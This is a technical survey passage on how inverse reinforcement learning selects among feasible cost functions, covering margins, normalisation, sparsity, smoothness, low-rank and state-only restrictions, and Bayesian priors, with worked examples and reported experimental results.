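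Suppose each action in the three-action example has its own weight, α is 1, and actions 2 and 3 each have a loss of 1. The method returns (−0.67, 0.33, 0.33), which has exactly the required gap of 1. The cost shrinks in proportion to 1/α above α = 1.5 but never reaches zero. If one demonstration in ten shows action 2, the method still returns the same cost at α = 1, because it incurs a penalty for violating that demonstration's margin and in effect treats the demonstration as a mistake.

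The loss function is a prior assumption about costs. If action 3 has a loss of 2 instead of 1, the selected costs change to (−1, 0, 1), so action 3 is now worse than action 2. The demonstrations still show only action 1, so this ranking comes entirely from the loss. Ratliff and colleagues recommend using the loss this way to mark certain choices as poor.

Maximum Margin Planning also suggests penalising the distance from a prior belief about the weights instead of from zero. This avoids the tie between the expert's action and another one that always results from projecting an infeasible prior cost. With ĉ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), the projection was (0.4, 0.4, 0.5). Maximum margin planning with α = 1 and a loss of 0.1 for actions 2 and 3 gives (0.35, 0.45, 0.5), which makes action 1 the only optimal action and leaves the prior's value for action 3 unchanged. A loss of 1 gives (−0.23, 0.77, 0.77),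 which removes the prior's distinction between actions 2 and 3. The margin therefore has to be small compared with the differences in ĉ that someone wants to keep.

Ratliff and colleagues tested their method on overhead images. After training on a single example route that followed a road, the planner followed roads in a different region, and after training on one that kept to the trees, it hid among the trees there. They also trained a classifier to predict the teacher's next move directly. It was typically right 70% to 85% of the time, but its errors added up to poor routes. These tests measure imitation, and Ratliff and colleagues say that their method does not assume the teacher has a true underlying cost.

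### Normalising the gaps or the rewards

In their 2024 work on continuous spaces, Kamoutsi and colleagues add one linear equation to the feasible set. It requires the slacks g(s,a) to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, or integrate to 1 if the spaces are continuous. Every slack is zero under a constant cost, or under a cost made from a constant by potential shaping, so neither can satisfy the equation. Their proof determines the slacks only in states where the process can start, so the result requires a starting distribution that covers the whole state space.

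All other feasible costs satisfy the equation after rescaling. In the three-action example, with c₁ set to zero, the equation allows (0, w, 1 − w) for every w between 0 and 1, including (0, 0, 1), which makes action 2 as good as the expert's action. Shaping leaves the slacks unchanged, so the equation cannot distinguish between shaped versions of a cost. Kamoutsi and colleagues also limit the total size of the coefficients that define c and u, which they describe as a regulariser.

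The equation affects which cost a learner chooses when the expert is imperfect. Suppose the expert takes three actions with probabilities 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, and the learner minimises the expert's excess cost subject to the equation. The excess cost is lowest when all the required slack is on the action the expert takes least, so the learner selects the cost (0, 0, 1), which gives an excess cost of 0.02. This cost makes actions 1 and 2 equally good, although the expert takes action 1 about eleven times as often as action 2.

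Kim and colleagues instead normalise the rewards. In terms of costs, every entry must be zero or negative, and the entries must add up to −1. This excludes the zero cost but still allows one constant cost. It also allows gaps of very different sizes, since (−1, 0, 0) and (−0.34, −0.33, −0.33) both satisfy it, with gaps of 1 and 0.01. Mixing enough of the constant cost into any allowed cost makes its gaps as small as desired without violating the normalisation.

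Requiring costs to be zero or negative has no effect on optimal policies in a process that never ends, because adding a constant can make any cost negative without changing which policies are optimal. The requirement matters if a task can end early and nothing counts afterwards, because ending early can never lower the total cost. Costs that are never positive therefore cannot explain an expert who hurries to finish because every step is unpleasant.

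### Separating demonstrators from a poor baseline

Kim and colleagues therefore need a further rule to choose among the costs that fit. A cost fits if, under it, each imperfect demonstrator's excess cost stays within a declared limit.

For example, suppose demonstrators A and B both take action 1 80% of the time, and the rest of the time A takes action 2 and B takes action 3. Each demonstrator's excess cost is limited to 0.2. Under the cost (−0.4, −0.6, 0), action 2 is best, and A's excess cost is only 0.16, so A's behaviour alone would allow this cost. B's behaviour rules it out because B's excess cost is 0.28.

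A constant cost stays within every limit, however many demonstrators there are, because each demonstrator's excess cost is zero under it. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the cost under which the demonstrators' average total cost is furthest below that of a baseline policy known to be much worse. If there is no obvious baseline, they suggest a policy that picks actions uniformly at random. In the example, this gives (−1, 0, 0). Without the limits on excess cost, the rule could always put the entire reward on the single state-action pair where the demonstrators' average occupancy exceeds the baseline's by the most.

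They also describe a version with a margin, which requires a slack of at least δ on every state-action pair that no demonstrator visits. A policy that spends a share m of its time on such pairs then has an excess cost of at least δm, minus the smallest declared limit. The margin treats whatever nobody tried as bad, so it penalises even a useful shortcut if all the demonstrators missed it.

The table sets the grid result described earlier beside two further experiments. A lower shortfall is better.

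| Experiment | Measure | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-by-20 grid, each demonstrator knows one shortcut, from 1 to 20 demonstrators | Shortfall | 0.389 to 0.043 | 0.564 to 0.550 |
| Same grid, the k-th demonstrator knows k shortcuts, from 1 to 20 demonstrators | Shortfall | 0.428 to 0.002 | 0.594 to 0.330 |
| Arithmetic tool use, 1 to 5 demonstrators | Average win rate | 0.702 | 0.323 |

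The last experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions that require up to five calls to tools such as "add" or "divide". Each demonstrator knew one tool and wrote a placeholder wherever the answer needed another. The win rate is the share of test questions on which the model scored the correct answer above an answer with one wrong tool name. With Kim and colleagues' method, this rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

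Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how maximum-entropy IRL pools its data. They prove that if one demonstrator nearly always takes the right action and enough others take the wrong one, the cost function fitted to the pooled data favours the wrong action. Their method can set the poor demonstrators' limit on excess cost to 1, which rules out no cost functions because the normalisation already keeps excess cost from exceeding 1.

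The experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from intersecting the feasible sets and how much from the baseline. In the tool-use task, the baseline answer has a placeholder in every call, so the method can learn from it that placeholders are bad. Maximum-entropy IRL does not get this information, and when there are five demonstrators, four of them write a placeholder in any given call. Giving both methods the baseline would help separate the two effects.

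The normalisation may also put maximum-entropy IRL at a disadvantage, because Kim and colleagues fit it with rewards that sum to one and a fixed level of randomness. In the three-action example with an entropy weight of 1, even the most extreme cost they allow, (−1, 0, 0), gives action 1 a probability of only 58%, so the method cannot reproduce a more consistent expert. In longer tasks, rewards add up over time and can produce stronger preferences, so the effect on the grid results may be smaller.

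The method also depends on the declared limits, which Kim and colleagues set to 0.1 for every demonstrator in both the grid and the tool-use experiments. They acknowledge that the true values may be unknown, and suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true cost. Suppose actions 1 and 2 have true costs −1 and 0, and a demonstrator always takes action 2. Its true excess cost is 1, but if its declared limit is 0.1, the method accepts only costs under which action 1 is better by at most 0.1. Constant costs satisfy any limits, so the exact problem always has a solution, and wrong limits cannot be detected from infeasibility.

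## Sparse, smooth, low-rank and state-only costs

People who cannot write down even a rough prior cost may still have a view about the form of the expert's cost. They may believe that only a few situations matter to the expert, or that it cares where it ends up and not how it gets there. The learner can use such a belief as a restriction and search only among costs of that form, or it can penalise departures from the form with a function ℓ(c) and minimise ℓ(c) over the feasible set. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses the second approach as a template for several penalties.

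| Belief about the cost | Penalty or restriction |
|---|---|
| Few state-action pairs matter | Sum of the absolute values of c(s,a) |
| The cost changes rarely over time | Number of steps t at which cₜ₊₁ differs from cₜ |
| The cost combines a few unknown features | Sum of the singular values of the matrix with columns c₀, c₁, … |
| The cost changes steadily along a path | Σ [(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]² |
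| The cost falls as a demonstration proceeds | Σ [max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]² |
| Only the state matters | c(s,a) = c(s) |

The zero cost is sparse, smooth, low-rank and state-only, so methods that favour these properties need either a margin or an expert that seeks entropy to rule it out.

Assuming a form for the cost determines it only if no other feasible cost has the same form. For an entropy-regularised expert in one fixed environment, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that feasible costs differ only by potential shaping and by changes in states the expert never visits. If the expert visits every state, the assumed form therefore determines the cost when shaping cannot turn one cost of that form into another.

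### Sparse costs

A sparse cost is zero on most state-action pairs. The number of nonzero entries is hard to minimise directly because it jumps as entries reach zero, so researchers usually minimise the sum of absolute values, which is convex.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, apply this penalty to a cost that another method has already learned. They search over potentials Φ for the shaped version with the smallest average of |c| or log(1 + |c|), because sparse costs are easier for people to read. In one test, the reward was nonzero only at a single goal square in a 10-by-10 grid. They altered this reward with three kinds of shaping, one random, and each time the search returned something close to the original.

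The search succeeded because the original was sparser than its shaped versions. In the corridor example it need not be. Suppose again that γ = 0.9, λ = 1 and the robot walks to its dock with probability 0.9 at each step. All four of these costs fit its behaviour exactly:

| Cost of (waiting, walking, dock) | Interpretation | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| (2.29, 0, 0) | Waiting is unpleasant | 2.29 |
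| (0, 0, −2.55) | Being at the dock is pleasant | 2.55 |
| (0, −22.9, 0) | Reaching the dock earns a single prize | 22.9 |
| (2.55, 2.55, 0) | Being in the corridor is unpleasant | 5.09 |

The first three costs have one nonzero entry each, so counting nonzero entries cannot distinguish them. The sum of absolute values favours the first. If the robot likes its dock, the true cost is sparse, as assumed, but the method still returns the wrong cost because shaping has moved the nonzero entry to a different action. If the robot dislikes the corridor, the true cost is not among the sparsest. It differs from the second cost only by a constant, which does not affect behaviour but doubles the number of nonzero entries.

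### Costs that change rarely

Shehab and colleagues study experts whose costs vary over time. An animal might explore for a while, become thirsty and head for water, then go home. They assume that the expert seeks entropy with λ = 1 and faces a deadline after T steps. The closed-form feasible set then has a separate potential for every step:

cₜ(s,a) = −log πₜ(a|s) + Φₜ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Φₜ₊₁(s′), with Φ_T = 0.

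A grid of 25 cells and 50 steps leaves 1,250 numbers free. To choose among these costs, Shehab and colleagues minimise the number of switches, meaning steps after which the cost changes. Problems of this kind are usually hard to solve exactly, but here a greedy algorithm does it by working backwards:

1. Start at the deadline, where the potential is known to be zero.
2. Ask whether one unchanging cost can explain the behaviour from step j to the end. This is a system of linear equations in the cost and the potentials, so a solver can check whether it has a solution.
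3. Find the earliest such j by bisection. Record it as a switch, and keep the cost and potentials that solve the system.
4. Treat the potential at step j as the new end condition, and repeat with the remaining steps until the interval reaches step 0.

By extending each interval as far back as possible, the greedy algorithm uses the fewest possible switches. A cost that explains an interval also explains any shorter interval inside it, so extending one interval never makes the remaining steps harder to explain. Counting back from the end, each switch in any other valid schedule comes at the same step as the corresponding greedy switch or later, so that schedule needs at least as many switches.

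The second reason is that the potential at the end of an interval does not affect whether one cost can explain the interval. Adding the same function to the potentials at every step changes the end potential, but it also adds the same shaping term to the cost at every step, so the cost remains constant over time. The printed proof by Shehab and colleagues changes the cost only in the interval's last step, which would itself create a switch. Shaping the cost equally at every step repairs the proof, so their theorem still holds.

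The algorithm guarantees the smallest number of switches. Several costs may achieve it, and the algorithm keeps whichever one the solver happens to return.

Cao and colleagues study the case where the cost never switches. They assume that the learner knows the terminal cost and that the expert could be in any state after some fixed number of steps. Under these assumptions, the cost is determined up to a constant if and only if different sequences of actions vary the time spent in each state enough to give as many independent equations as there are states.

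In the corridor, assuming that the cost stays the same until a known deadline separates costs that sparsity could not, and two steps are enough. On the last step, the robot's choice depends only on the immediate costs of waiting and walking. If waiting itself is penalised, as under (2.29, 0, 0), the robot still walks 91% of the time. If the cost only favours being at the dock, it walks half the time, because the task ends before it can benefit from arriving.

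### Finding the switches from samples

In practice the learner has to estimate the expert's policy from the frequency of each action, and even a small error destroys exact constancy. Shehab and colleagues therefore let each equation for the feasible set miss by a margin. If the data contain n visits to a state at a given step, they set

ε = √( log(2/(1 − δ)) / (2n) )

for a confidence level δ, and allow an error of ε/(π̂ − ε) in the logarithm of an estimated probability π̂. The margin is widest for rare actions.

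They tested the algorithm on a 5-by-5 grid with five actions and 50 steps. Wind sometimes pushed the agent into a neighbouring cell. The true reward had random values between 0 and 1 and changed at five random times. Each change added a random amount, with a maximum of between 0.1 and 0.4, to every entry. They scored the recovered intervals with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random guesses. The table gives means over ten reward functions.

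| Trajectories | Adjusted Rand index | Switches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact policy | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 8,000,000 | 1.000 | 5.0 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.968 | 4.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.726 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 0.393 | 1.1 |

The method needs millions of trajectories even on a grid of 25 cells, because the margins are too wide with fewer. Shehab and colleagues set δ to 0.9999. If visits are spread evenly over the grid, 200,000 trajectories give 8,000 visits per cell at each step, and an action with probability 0.2 has a margin of 0.14. Many of the changes in reward are no larger than that. With 8,000,000 trajectories, the margin falls to 0.02.

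When data are scarce, the method finds too few switches. The true cost normally satisfies the loosened equations, so the minimum number of switches cannot exceed the true number, and wide margins allow costs with fewer switches to satisfy them too. To a user with little data, the expert's priorities would therefore look more stable than they are. The scores measure only the timing of the switches, not how close the recovered costs were to the true ones.

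### Costs built from a few unknown features

An expert's priorities may also drift continuously while its concerns stay the same. Its cost is then a weighted sum of a few features with changing weights,

cₜ(s,a) = Σₖ wₖ,ₜ fₖ(s,a).

Most feature-based methods require someone to supply the features fₖ. Shehab and colleagues treat both the features and their weights as unknown. Searching for both directly is hard because the unknowns multiply each other, so they instead arrange the costs as a matrix with one column per step. The rank of this matrix, the number of linearly independent columns, equals the smallest number of features that can produce the costs.

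Minimising rank is still hard, so they minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This makes the problem convex, and is analogous to replacing the number of nonzero entries in a vector with the sum of their absolute values. Minimising the nuclear norm does not always minimise rank. A matrix whose only nonzero singular value is 3 has rank one and nuclear norm 3, while a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a lower nuclear norm, 2, but a higher rank, two.

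Assuming that costs are low-rank does not uniquely determine the features. If "at home" and "at the water" explain an expert's costs, so do their sum and difference. Shehab and colleagues generated costs from these two features with randomly drifting weights, and had to align the recovered features with the true ones before comparing them. The aligned features matched the true ones closely. A dynamic IRL method by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow gave noisier results, but it was given far fewer demonstrations because it could not handle as many.

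Shehab and colleagues also tested whether the recovered costs still worked when the grid changed. They gave each method the expert's policy from an open grid, then used the recovered costs to plan in two other grids. One had added barriers, and the other had "sticky" cells, where every action had an 80% chance of leaving the agent in place. The scores are log-likelihoods of optimal behaviour under the true cost, so values nearer zero are better.

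| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true cost | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Planned with the low-rank cost | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Planned with the dynamic IRL cost | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Planned with an unchanging maximum-entropy cost | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Expert's old policy, unaltered | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The low-rank cost came close to the true one in both grids. In the grid with barriers, planning with either baseline's cost did worse than reusing the expert's old policy. The maximum-entropy baseline had the true features but fitted a fixed cost to a changing expert. The low-rank method had an advantage because the true cost was in fact low-rank, with rank two. None of these experiments covers an expert whose cost lacks the assumed structure.

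### Smooth costs along a trajectory

Penalties on a cost's form mattered more once researchers began to represent costs with neural networks. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) fitted networks with roughly 3,000 to 16,000 parameters to a few dozen demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. Their method is a version of maximum-entropy IRL that improves a policy and the cost together, using the policy's attempts as examples of what the expert does not do.

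Earlier methods penalised the size of the cost's parameters. Finn and colleagues found that this was often insufficient for neural networks, because different parameters can have very different effects on the cost. For example, in a network that computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x) with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, raising w₁ by 0.1 changes the output at x = 1 by 0.01, whereas raising w₂ by 0.1 changes it by 1. Setting w₁ = w₂ = 1 gives the same function, but the sum of the squared weights is 2 instead of about 100. A penalty on the weights therefore doesn't reliably favour well-behaved costs over erratic ones.

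Finn and colleagues penalised the cost's behaviour instead. Their first penalty is the sum over a trajectory of

[(c(xₜ₊₁) − c(xₜ)) − (c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁))]²,

where xₜ is the state at step t. It is zero when the cost changes at a constant rate. A trajectory with costs 5, 4, 3, 2 has no penalty, and one with costs 5, 4, 4, 0 has a penalty of 17. Jenner and Gleave's smoothness penalty uses the difference between consecutive costs instead, so it favours costs that stay level. Smoothness can also take the form of a prior distribution, as in Gaussian-process methods.

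The second penalty applies only to demonstrations, and suits tasks in which the expert makes steady progress towards a goal:

[max(0, c(xₜ) − c(xₜ₋₁) − 1)]².

Finn and colleagues describe this penalty as encouraging the cost to fall at every step, but the printed formula penalises only rises of more than 1. With +1 in place of −1, it would penalise every step where the cost does not fall by at least 1.

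The experiments removed each penalty in turn on simulated reaching and peg-insertion tasks, with two ways of initialising the method. The constant-rate penalty helped in all four settings, and the other penalty helped in three. Without the constant-rate penalty, the robot arm never got the peg into the hole.

A physical robot then learned from 25 to 30 human demonstrations to put a plate in a dish rack and to pour almonds into a cup. It succeeded at pouring 84.7% of the time when it continued to learn the cost while practising with the cup in a new position, but only 34% of the time when it trained a new policy on a cost that was already fixed. Both methods succeeded 100% of the time on the dish task. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations only locally. Both penalties act only along trajectories that the robot or its teacher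 has already produced, so they don't directly constrain the cost elsewhere.

A competing method, relative entropy IRL, used the same network costs and penalties but succeeded at pouring only 10% of the time and never at the dish task. The penalties therefore do not explain the whole improvement, and the adaptive choice of comparison trajectories must have mattered a great deal.

### Costs that depend only on the state

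Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted costs that still work when the environment changes. A shaped cost may not. For example, if the left button opens a pleasant room and the right button an unpleasant one, a shaped cost can be lower for pressing the left button and zero in both rooms. If someone then swaps the wiring, an agent that plans with this cost still presses the left button and walks into the unpleasant room.

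Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a classifier as GAIL does. To keep the cost from becoming constant when the apprentice succeeds, Fu and colleagues build the apprentice's policy π into the classifier, which estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

e^(−F) / (e^(−F) + π(a|s)),

where F is the learned cost. When the apprentice matches the expert, this probability is ½ everywhere, so F = −log π_E(a|s), where π_E is the expert's policy. This is the feasible cost with Φ = 0. It penalises departures from the expert's habits, whatever purpose those habits served.

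Fu and colleagues therefore split F into two parts,

F(s,a,s′) = c(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

and keep only c(s) after training. The function Φ is there to absorb the shaping. Gleave and Toyer point out that F as a whole must still depend on the action or the next state, even if the true cost does not, because the expert's action probabilities do.

To see why dropping the action can remove shaping, suppose that two state-only costs c and c̃ both fit the expert. They differ by a shaping term, so for some function Δ and every action a,

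c̃(s) − c(s) = Δ(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Δ(s′).

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of Δ in the next state must be the same for every action. If transitions are deterministic, Δ must take the same value at all states that the agent can reach from s in one step. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, Δ is constant and the two costs differ only by a constant. Fu and colleagues call this requirement on the environment decomposability.

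The corridor satisfies this condition, because the robot can either stay in the corridor or reach the dock. The state-only costs that fit are (2.55, 2.55, 0) and its shifts by a constant. The sparsity penalty explained the same behaviour by making waiting unpleasant, whereas the state-only assumption explains it by making the corridor unpleasant, and we cannot tell from the data which assumption is right.

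Cao and colleagues show that a state-only cost can explain a policy only if a certain system of equations has a solution. The system has one unknown per state and, for each state, one equation for every action beyond the first. With 16 states and four actions, that is 48 equations in 16 unknowns, so most policies have no state-only explanation. For such cases, they suggest a least-squares solution, which in a certain sense makes the cost depend on the action as little as possible.

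### Transfer experiments with state-only costs

Fu and colleagues began with random environments of this size, with reward in a single state. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and planning with it was optimal after they replaced the transition law. The state-action version recovered a shaped reward, and planning with it under the new law did little better than random behaviour.

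They then used two simulated control tasks. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze, and the opening moved from one side to the other after training. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run, and then had to move with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. Fu and colleagues report these mean scores over five runs, where higher is better:

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
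|---|---|---|
| Planning with the true cost | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Adversarial IRL, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, with actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy learned by GAIL, reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Trajectory-based adversarial method, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |

The state-only cost nearly matched the true one in the maze. With the ant, it scored less than half as much as the true cost, but it was the only learned cost that made the ant move forward. The last row shows that the restriction does not help a method that cannot fit the original task. The restriction can also lower performance when the environment does not change. On Half-Cheetah, a running task, state-only adversarial IRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 when the cost could depend on actions.

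### When shaping survives the restriction

Some ordinary environments are not decomposable. Suppose an agent on a chessboard must move to an adjacent square at every step. Every move changes the colour of its square, so no white square is linked to a black one. Raising the cost of every white square by 1 and lowering that of every black square by 1 leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, because it alternates between colours whatever it does. The environment becomes decomposable if the agent is also allowed to stand still.

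In some physical systems, a state-only cost can still contain a shaping term. Suppose an action changes a vehicle's velocity immediately but its position only one step later. The next position then depends on the current position and velocity, not on the action, so the shaping term for any function Φ of position is a function of the current state.

Random transitions require a stronger condition. Cao and colleagues note that Fu and colleagues did not state the role of actions precisely, and that their condition is insufficient on some readings. For example, an agent with only one action may be able to reach every state from every other, so all states are linked, but its behaviour gives no information about its cost. The exact requirement is that a function Δ of the state must be constant if, in each state, its expected value at the next state is the same for every action. Linked states are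 enough if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) likewise limits the original result to state-only costs, deterministic transitions, linked states and training that reaches the exact optimum.

Another proposed correction does not work. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) replace decomposability with the condition that P̄ − I has rank one less than the number of states, where P̄ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy and I is the identity matrix. Averaging over the expert's policy discards the differences between actions, which identify the cost. With two states and one action that leads to either state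 with equal probability, the rank is 1, as required, but every cost fits. The chessboard also meets the condition if the agent uses every move. Conversely, if a robot can stand still or enter either of two rooms that it can never leave, the condition fails, although the robot's state-only cost is determined up to a constant.

Zhang and colleagues use their condition to argue that the poor transfer reported in later work comes from unstable training rather than a flaw in adversarial IRL. They prove that large random transition matrices almost always satisfy the condition, but the condition does not guarantee identification, so the proof does not support their argument. Unstable training may still be part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues obtained better transfer by learning the cost with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, then planning in the new environment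 with an algorithm that reuses old data.

Jenner and Gleave's grid experiments also point to errors in training. Jenner and Gleave applied their sparsity and smoothness penalties to costs that adversarial IRL had learned from an expert's demonstrations. Shaping could not bring these costs close to the true one, so the error went beyond choosing the wrong member of the feasible set.

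## Probability distributions over costs

People are often unsure what an expert wants. They may think, for example, that the robot in the corridor probably dislikes waiting but may just like its dock. Bayesian IRL expresses such beliefs as a prior distribution, which gives each cost function a probability before anyone sees the expert's behaviour. The demonstrations then change these probabilities, producing a posterior distribution over costs rather than a single cost. Ramachandran and Amir introduced the method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007).

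### From the prior to the posterior

Updating the prior requires a rule that gives the probability of the expert's actions under each cost. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to

e^(−βQ*(s,a)),

where Q*(s,a) is the total discounted cost of taking action a and behaving optimally afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the expert picks good actions, and 1/β is the temperature. At β = 0 the expert acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the best action. This softmax rule resembles the entropy-seeking expert of maximum-entropy IRL, except that Q* ignores the expert's own future randomness.

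The likelihood of the demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all observed actions. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a cost is proportional to its likelihood times its prior probability.

In the three-action example, suppose only two costs are possible: (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), with prior probability 0.9, and (0, 1, 1), with prior probability 0.1. At temperature 1, the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.344 under the first cost and 0.576 under the second. Each observation of action 1 therefore multiplies the odds of (0, 1, 1) by 1.67. Five such observations multiply the odds by 13.1, from 1:9 to about 1.46:1, which raises the probability of (0, 1, 1) from 0.1 to 0.59. Ten raise it to 0.95. If the expert instead takes action 2 after the first five observations, the probability falls from 0.59 to 0.47. It does not fall to zero because the softmax rule allows for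 mistakes, whereas an exactly optimal expert would never take action 2 under (0, 1, 1).

Ramachandran and Amir's published posterior formula treats the softmax's denominator as a constant, although the denominator depends on the cost. Taken literally, the formula would make a cost more probable whenever all its entries fell by the same amount. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the denominator in full, as in the calculation above.

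When every entry of the cost can take many values, nobody can list all the costs. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which moves around a grid of cost functions:

1. Start at a random cost and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring cost on the grid.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed cost. If it is not, update it, which usually takes only a few steps.
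4. Move to the proposed cost if its posterior probability is higher. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posterior probabilities.

In the long run, the share of time the algorithm spends at each cost equals that cost's posterior probability. For example, with a uniform prior and five observations of action 1, it accepts a move from (0, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 0.9) 90% of the time.

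Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, the number of steps their sampler needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states N, provided that the costs lie in a range proportional to 1/N. They consider this condition harmless because the costs can be rescaled afterwards. In a softmax model, however, shrinking the costs makes the expert's choices more random, so the guarantee covers only cases where the data change the relative probabilities of costs by a limited factor.

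### Priors as penalties

The most probable cost under the posterior minimises

−log P(demonstrations | c) − log P(c).

The first part measures misfit and the second is a cost regulariser. If each entry has an independent Gaussian prior with mean ĉ(s,a) and standard deviation σ, the regulariser is Σ (c − ĉ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant. The sum is the squared distance from a prior cost, with weight α = 1/(2σ²), so a narrower prior gives a larger weight. A Laplace prior, whose density is proportional to e^(−|c − ĉ|/b), gives the absolute distance with weight 1/b. A uniform prior adds no penalty within its range and excludes everything outside it.

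The table shows the most probable cost after five observations of action 1 at temperature 1.

| Prior on each entry | Penalty | Most probable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0, σ = 1 | ½ Σ c² | (−1.22, 0.61, 0.61) |
| Laplace, centre 0, b = 1 | Σ \|c\| | (−2.08, 0, 0) |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | None within the range | (−1, 1, 1) |

Ramachandran and Amir suggest Gaussian or Laplace priors for problems where most states have negligible rewards. For planning tasks with a few goals, they suggest a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. They also state, without giving a proof, that Ng and Russell's margin rule returns the most probable cost under a Laplace prior when the expert is optimal and its policy is fully known. With a softmax likelihood the match is only approximate, because widening the gap in value between the expert's action and the next-best one adds to the margin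 rule's score at a constant rate but adds less and less to the likelihood.

Choi and Kim extended the idea by replacing the softmax likelihood with e^(βf), where f is any score for how well a cost fits the demonstrations. They showed that different choices of f and of the prior reproduce many earlier algorithms. One is Neu and Szepesvári's policy matching, which compares the expert's action probabilities with those of a policy computed from the cost.

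| Method | Score f | Prior |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's method for sampled behaviour | Minus the expert's excess cost | Uniform |
| Maximum margin planning, without its loss function | Based on the expert's excess cost or its square | Gaussian |
| Policy matching | Minus the squared differences in action probabilities | Uniform |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | Log-probability of the demonstrated paths | Uniform |

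Junca and Leiva's relaxed problem has the same form, with the expert's excess cost as the misfit. Its solution is therefore the most probable cost under a Gaussian prior centred on ĉ with standard deviation σ for each entry, where α = 1/(2βσ²). At β = 1, their weight α = 1 corresponds to σ = 0.71.

Some of these scores are not proper likelihoods, because e^(βf) does not sum to one over the possible behaviours. This affects which costs the method prefers. With excess cost as the score and a uniform prior, all costs in the feasible set tie. The softmax likelihood, which is normalised, breaks the tie in favour of costs with larger gaps between the observed behaviour and the alternatives.

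### The most probable cost or the average cost

Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the posterior mean rather than the most probable cost. The mean has the lowest expected squared error. A policy that is optimal for the mean cost also has the lowest expected total cost over the posterior, because a policy's total cost is linear in c. They add that the posterior typically has several peaks, and the highest one may represent the distribution poorly. After five observations in the two-cost example, the mean is (0.16, 0.76, 0.80), while the most probable cost is (0, 1, 1).

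Choi and Kim prefer the most probable cost to the posterior mean. They argue that the mean averages over the entire space, including infinitely many costs under which the expert's behaviour would not be optimal. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The true costs are −0.1 at the left end, −1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the agent should always try to move right. Choi and Kim gave the learner the three middle costs and the optimal action in every state. For the two unknown costs they used Gaussian priors centred on the true values and limited to the range from −1 to 0. The most probable cost gave the correct policy, but the posterior mean made "return" the optimal action at the left end.

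This prior gave the most probable cost an advantage over the mean cost, because its peak was at the true values, but cutting off everything outside the range moved its means to about −0.47 and −0.54. With a uniform prior, which has no peak, the most probable cost still gave the correct policy, while the mean cost gave the wrong action in two states.

Choi and Kim's grid results are more mixed than their summary, in which the most probable cost consistently does better than the posterior mean. With the true Gaussian prior, the most probable cost gave more accurate weights and a better policy in all four settings where they could compute both estimates, though the differences were usually small. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean was closer to the true weights in all four settings, while the most probable cost gave the better policy in three. The choice of prior affected the error in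 the weights more than the choice of estimate did. In the smallest setting, replacing the uniform prior with the true one reduced the error of the most probable cost from 4.45 to 0.83 and that of the mean from 3.27 to 0.86.

Choi and Kim judge a cost by whether it reproduces the expert's policy, whereas the argument for the mean is based on expected performance and depends on believing the prior.

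### Differences that data cannot settle

Adding 5 to every entry of (0, 1, 1) gives (5, 6, 6). The softmax rule gives the same action probabilities under both costs, because the extra factor e^(−5β/(1 − γ)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Every possible set of demonstrations therefore has the same likelihood under both costs, so by Bayes' theorem the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities.

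Suppose the prior probabilities are 0.85 for (0.4, 0.4, 0.5), 0.10 for (0, 1, 1) and 0.05 for (5, 6, 6). As observations of action 1 accumulate, the probability of (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) approaches zero. The probabilities of the other two approach ⅔ and ⅓, keeping their prior ratio of 2:1.

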